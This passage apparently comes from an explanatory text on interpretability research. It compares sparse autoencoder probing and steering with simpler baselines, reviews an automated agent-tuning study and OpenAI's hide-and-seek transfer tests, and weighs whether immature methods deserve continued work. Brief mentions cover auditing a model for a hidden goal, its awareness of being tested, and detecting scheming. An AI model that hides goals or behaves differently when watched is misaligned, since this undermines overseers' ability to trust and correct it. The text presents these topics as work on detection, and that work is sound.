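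The probes also often did worse than logistic regression when the test data differed from the training data. Google DeepMind had predicted the opposite because it thought a classifier built from understandable concepts would be more robust. In one failure, a feature for the phrase "living room" scored 0.99 at classifying English sentences, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.64 on French translations because it wasn't active on the French phrase at all.

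An earlier experiment by other researchers found a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. It used one dataset and combined information from every token in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they also combined information across tokens, the result depended on whether the competing methods could do so too.

| Comparison | Share of datasets on which autoencoder probes won |
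|---|---|
| Both sides use the last token | 2.2% |
| Autoencoder probes combine all tokens, competitors use the last one | 19.6% |
| Both sides may combine tokens or use the last one | 8.7% |

Comparing the method with a probe that learns which tokens to attend to changed the result. A team that had stopped at the middle row would have reported a promising method.

The experiments also tested the old score, sparsity. Autoencoders with more active features are less sparse, but they gave better probes. A team that had increased sparsity would therefore have made its autoencoder less useful for probing. Probing is itself only a proxy for usefulness, as Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge, and even a perfect list of the model's concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

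### Steering with better labels

Researchers also steer a model by fixing one feature at a high value while the model runs, so that its text moves towards that feature's concept. *AxBench* (2025) is a benchmark for steering. A language model rates each steered response from 0 to 2 on fluency, on following the instruction and on including the concept, and the benchmark takes the harmonic mean of the three ratings. A response rated 2, 2 and 1 gets 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/1) = 1.5. A response that is fluent and includes the concept but ignores the instruction is rated 2, 0 and 2 and gets 0, although its ordinary average is 1.33.

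On this benchmark, sparse autoencoders did worse than simple methods, and asking for the concept in the prompt worked best. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that the features had poor labels. Language models had written the earlier labels by describing what each feature seemed to respond to. Jørgensen and Hansen instead used the topic tags that users give their posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. A feature that is active in posts tagged "baseball" and rarely elsewhere gets the label "baseball".

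They kept the 50 best matches between features and tags and chose a steering strength for each feature, whereas AxBench had used one strength for all features. They tuned their method on one layer of the model and seven forums, and held out another layer and four more forums for testing. With the new labels, steering on several forums did about as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, had done in AxBench, but it still did worse than prompting.

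The gain is evidence that AxBench underrated the features, but the comparison with LoRA is uneven. The LoRA score comes from the original benchmark and its original concepts. Prompting also improved with the new labels, perhaps because they were simpler, so LoRA might have improved too. Keeping only the best matches shows that some features steer well, but this is less useful to someone who needs a particular concept, which may have no good feature. The judge also adds some noise. Jørgensen and Hansen found responses that clearly matched the concept but still scored 0 for it.

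They expect prompting to remain hard to beat because developers train models to follow prompts. They describe steering with features as controlled damage to the model, but see value in it for research. If increasing a feature's activation makes the model write about baseball, then a "baseball" label describes something the feature causes, not just something it occurs with.

### What the features are still good for

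Google DeepMind's team deprioritised sparse autoencoders because of their poor results in probing and in unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The team judged the method not useful enough to justify the effort the field was putting into it, though they didn't call it useless. Later work on Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests also found that autoencoder vectors did no better than simple contrasts between prompts.

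The team considers sparse autoencoders a powerful way to find things nobody was looking for. Researchers have used them to discover that models represent whether they know a person or thing, and that models sometimes plan ahead. Their features have also helped uncover a hidden goal in an auditing game like the one described in the previous section. But once researchers know what they want to study, the team thinks it is better to build a dataset for it.

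Kantamneni and colleagues' work contains two small examples of this. One feature, which seemed to detect ungrammatical text, often didn't match the labels of a well-known grammar dataset. The combined vote of three language models on 1,000 of the dataset's sentences differed from 25% of the labels. Another feature separated human-written from machine-written text but responded mostly to punctuation. The machine-written samples more often ended in a full stop and the human ones in a space, so a classifier could do well without learning anything about who wrote the text.

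Logistic regression could also find both flaws, and the researchers count this against the autoencoders. However, they ran it after the autoencoders' features had revealed where to look, which made its task easier than the autoencoders' had been. A fairer test would give the same flawed dataset to two groups, one with autoencoders and one with simple classifiers, and measure how often each finds the flaw. Both groups should also receive some datasets without flaws, because sparse autoencoders can yield plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

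### An automated search with held-out tests

Equal tuning is harder to guarantee when a program does the tuning, because it can try far more variants than a person would. In *Pando* (2026), the coding agent Claude Code spent about 25.5 hours and $600 trying 78 variants of another agent that interprets models, in order to improve it. During development, it could measure the variants only on models that make decisions about car purchases without explaining them. The researchers then checked each improved version on other scenarios and on models that give misleading explanations.

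The research agent started from a combination of two simple methods. One forces the first words of a model's answer, and the other uses gradients to measure how strongly each part of the input affects the output. The agent replaced the gradients with an existing method called RelP, then added rules for generating candidate explanations, structured prompts for checking them and a more compact format.

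The final agent was only 1 to 2 percentage points more accurate than RelP, mostly within the margin of error. The gain in field F1, a second score, was more robust, at 3 to 5 points, and the improvements carried over to the new scenarios. Switching from gradients to RelP had improved results about as much as all the later changes combined. Comparing the final agent only with its starting point would have made the search seem responsible for a gain that a published method could largely provide.

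Checking after each improvement carries the same risk as trying many shaping rewards. If results on the new scenarios influence which variant is kept, a lead of a point or two could be luck. The safest design reserves another set of scenarios for a single check at the end.

### Hide-and-seek agents on new tasks

Even a fair comparison on the original task can't show whether a system has learned a skill that it can use elsewhere. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider et al., 2020) tested this on agents that had learned to use tools without any reward for doing so. The agents played hide-and-seek in teams of one to three, in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. Hiders got +1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and seekers got the opposite. The seekers couldn't move for the first 40% of each round, which gave the hiders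 time to prepare.

At first, the hiders ran away and the seekers chased them. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in, and 10 million rounds later the hiders began to lock the ramps away. By 380 million rounds, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter, which the researchers hadn't expected. This worked because the simulation let an agent move a box while standing on it. The hiders then learned to lock every box before building.

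Baker and colleagues point out that the reward can't measure this progress, because neither side may win more often when both improve. The distance that boxes move doesn't show whether the agents move them for a purpose. The researchers therefore built five new single-agent tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. For each task, they replaced the last layer of the trained network and continued training. They compared the resulting agents with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained with a count-based exploration bonus, which rewards novelty. They ran three random seeds per task, except for building from a plan, where they ran six.

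| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear behind walls and report how many went each way | Slightly worse than training with the exploration bonus |
| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes must be locked, and lock them | Slightly better than both alternatives |
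| Building from a plan | Place boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Building a shelter | Enclose a cylinder with boxes | Same final reward as training from scratch, but slower to learn |

Shelter building is the task closest to what the hiders had learned, but it is one of the two where hide-and-seek gave no advantage. OpenAI concluded in its own summary that the agents clearly had the skill of moving objects precisely to build a shelter, but couldn't use it in another setting with only a little further training.

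*Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* also tests agents from each of the six stages on the new tasks, to see whether the emergence of tool use mattered. On lock and return, performance rose with every stage, and the last stage did 20% better than the first. On object counting, agents from the first stage did extremely well, but later ones lost the ability. On the two building tasks, the stage made little difference, and agents that had never used a tool did about as well as agents that had mastered them.

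Hide-and-seek improved the agents' memory and navigation, but their gains on new tasks didn't come from the emergent tool use. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills are so entangled with the original game that further training can't easily separate them. They conjecture that the gains came from reusing the network's way of representing objects. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

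Without further training, the agents also kept most of their performance when the researchers added hiders, ramps or boxes to the original game. A team that tested only such variations would have reported that the skills generalise. The new tasks therefore need to change the agent's goal as well as the number of objects.

The comparison with training from scratch leaves out one cost. If a round has 240 steps, 380 million rounds take about 91 billion steps, and the agents trained from scratch got nothing comparable. Write P for the cost of the first training, and s and f for the cost of learning a new task from scratch and after the first training. Across n tasks, the first training saves computation only if

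n > P / (s − f).

If the first training saved 1 billion steps per task, it would take 92 tasks to save as many steps as it used. That can be worthwhile for a system that many people will adapt, and the number of tasks doesn't matter if the first training leads to a better final result than any amount of training from scratch would. But a claim that training is "faster" needs this calculation.

### Methods that need time to mature

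Comparisons like these can come too early. Existing methods may have had years of refinement, and a team that drops a new one after a single poor result may lose something valuable. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, Christopher Potts (2025) describes seeing neural networks, text generation and reinforcement learning go from unfashionable to central. He is therefore reluctant to dismiss a whole area and prefers to judge it claim by claim.

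Potts also argues that interpretability has already improved models. In 2013, two researchers used a new method for explaining image classifiers to find one that outperformed earlier ones. The discovery of induction heads, a mechanism inside language models, led to better designs for a different type of model. These are good examples of analysis improving models, but they don't show that a particular tool will do so. His list of once-dismissed fields also leaves out those that stayed obscure.

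Potts conceded that he still had no safety success story to point to. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed it from the model's behaviour, found the causes by informal analysis and fixed it through training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, no study of the model's internals played a part. The Sonnet 4.5 audit later that year is a better candidate for a success story, although it didn't need the more elaborate tools.

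Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that interpretability could be a richer form of evaluation than benchmark scores, because it can explain why a model behaves as it does. They say this depends on whether we can trust interpretability. Comparing it with simple methods is one of the main ways to earn that trust.

Sparse autoencoders give some evidence on whether waiting helps. More than a year after AxBench, better labels improved their steering, so the early result did underrate them. But when Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight autoencoder designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, the newer designs were only slightly better for probing, and the trend wasn't statistically significant.

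A team should decide separately whether to use a method now and whether to keep developing it. One fair comparison is enough to decide whether to use it. Continued development should depend on whether the gap is closing, and measuring that takes repeated comparisons against baselines that have also received further work. It is reasonable to keep working on a method that trails by 20 points, then 14, then 9, but if it trails by 20 points each time, its supporters need to explain what will change. Google DeepMind made roughly this distinction when it moved most of its effort away from sparse autoencoders but stayed interested in using them to find evidence that a model is scheming.

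A method can also be worth developing because a simpler one will stop working. Potts would rely mainly on behavioural tests today but still invest in interpretability, since he expects those tests to fail as the stakes rise and models face more adversarial conditions. Teams can check this now by creating such conditions, as *Pando* does with models that give no explanation or a misleading one. In the shutdown study, researchers could hide the chain of thought from a second group and see whether that group can still tell from the model's internals that it was confused.
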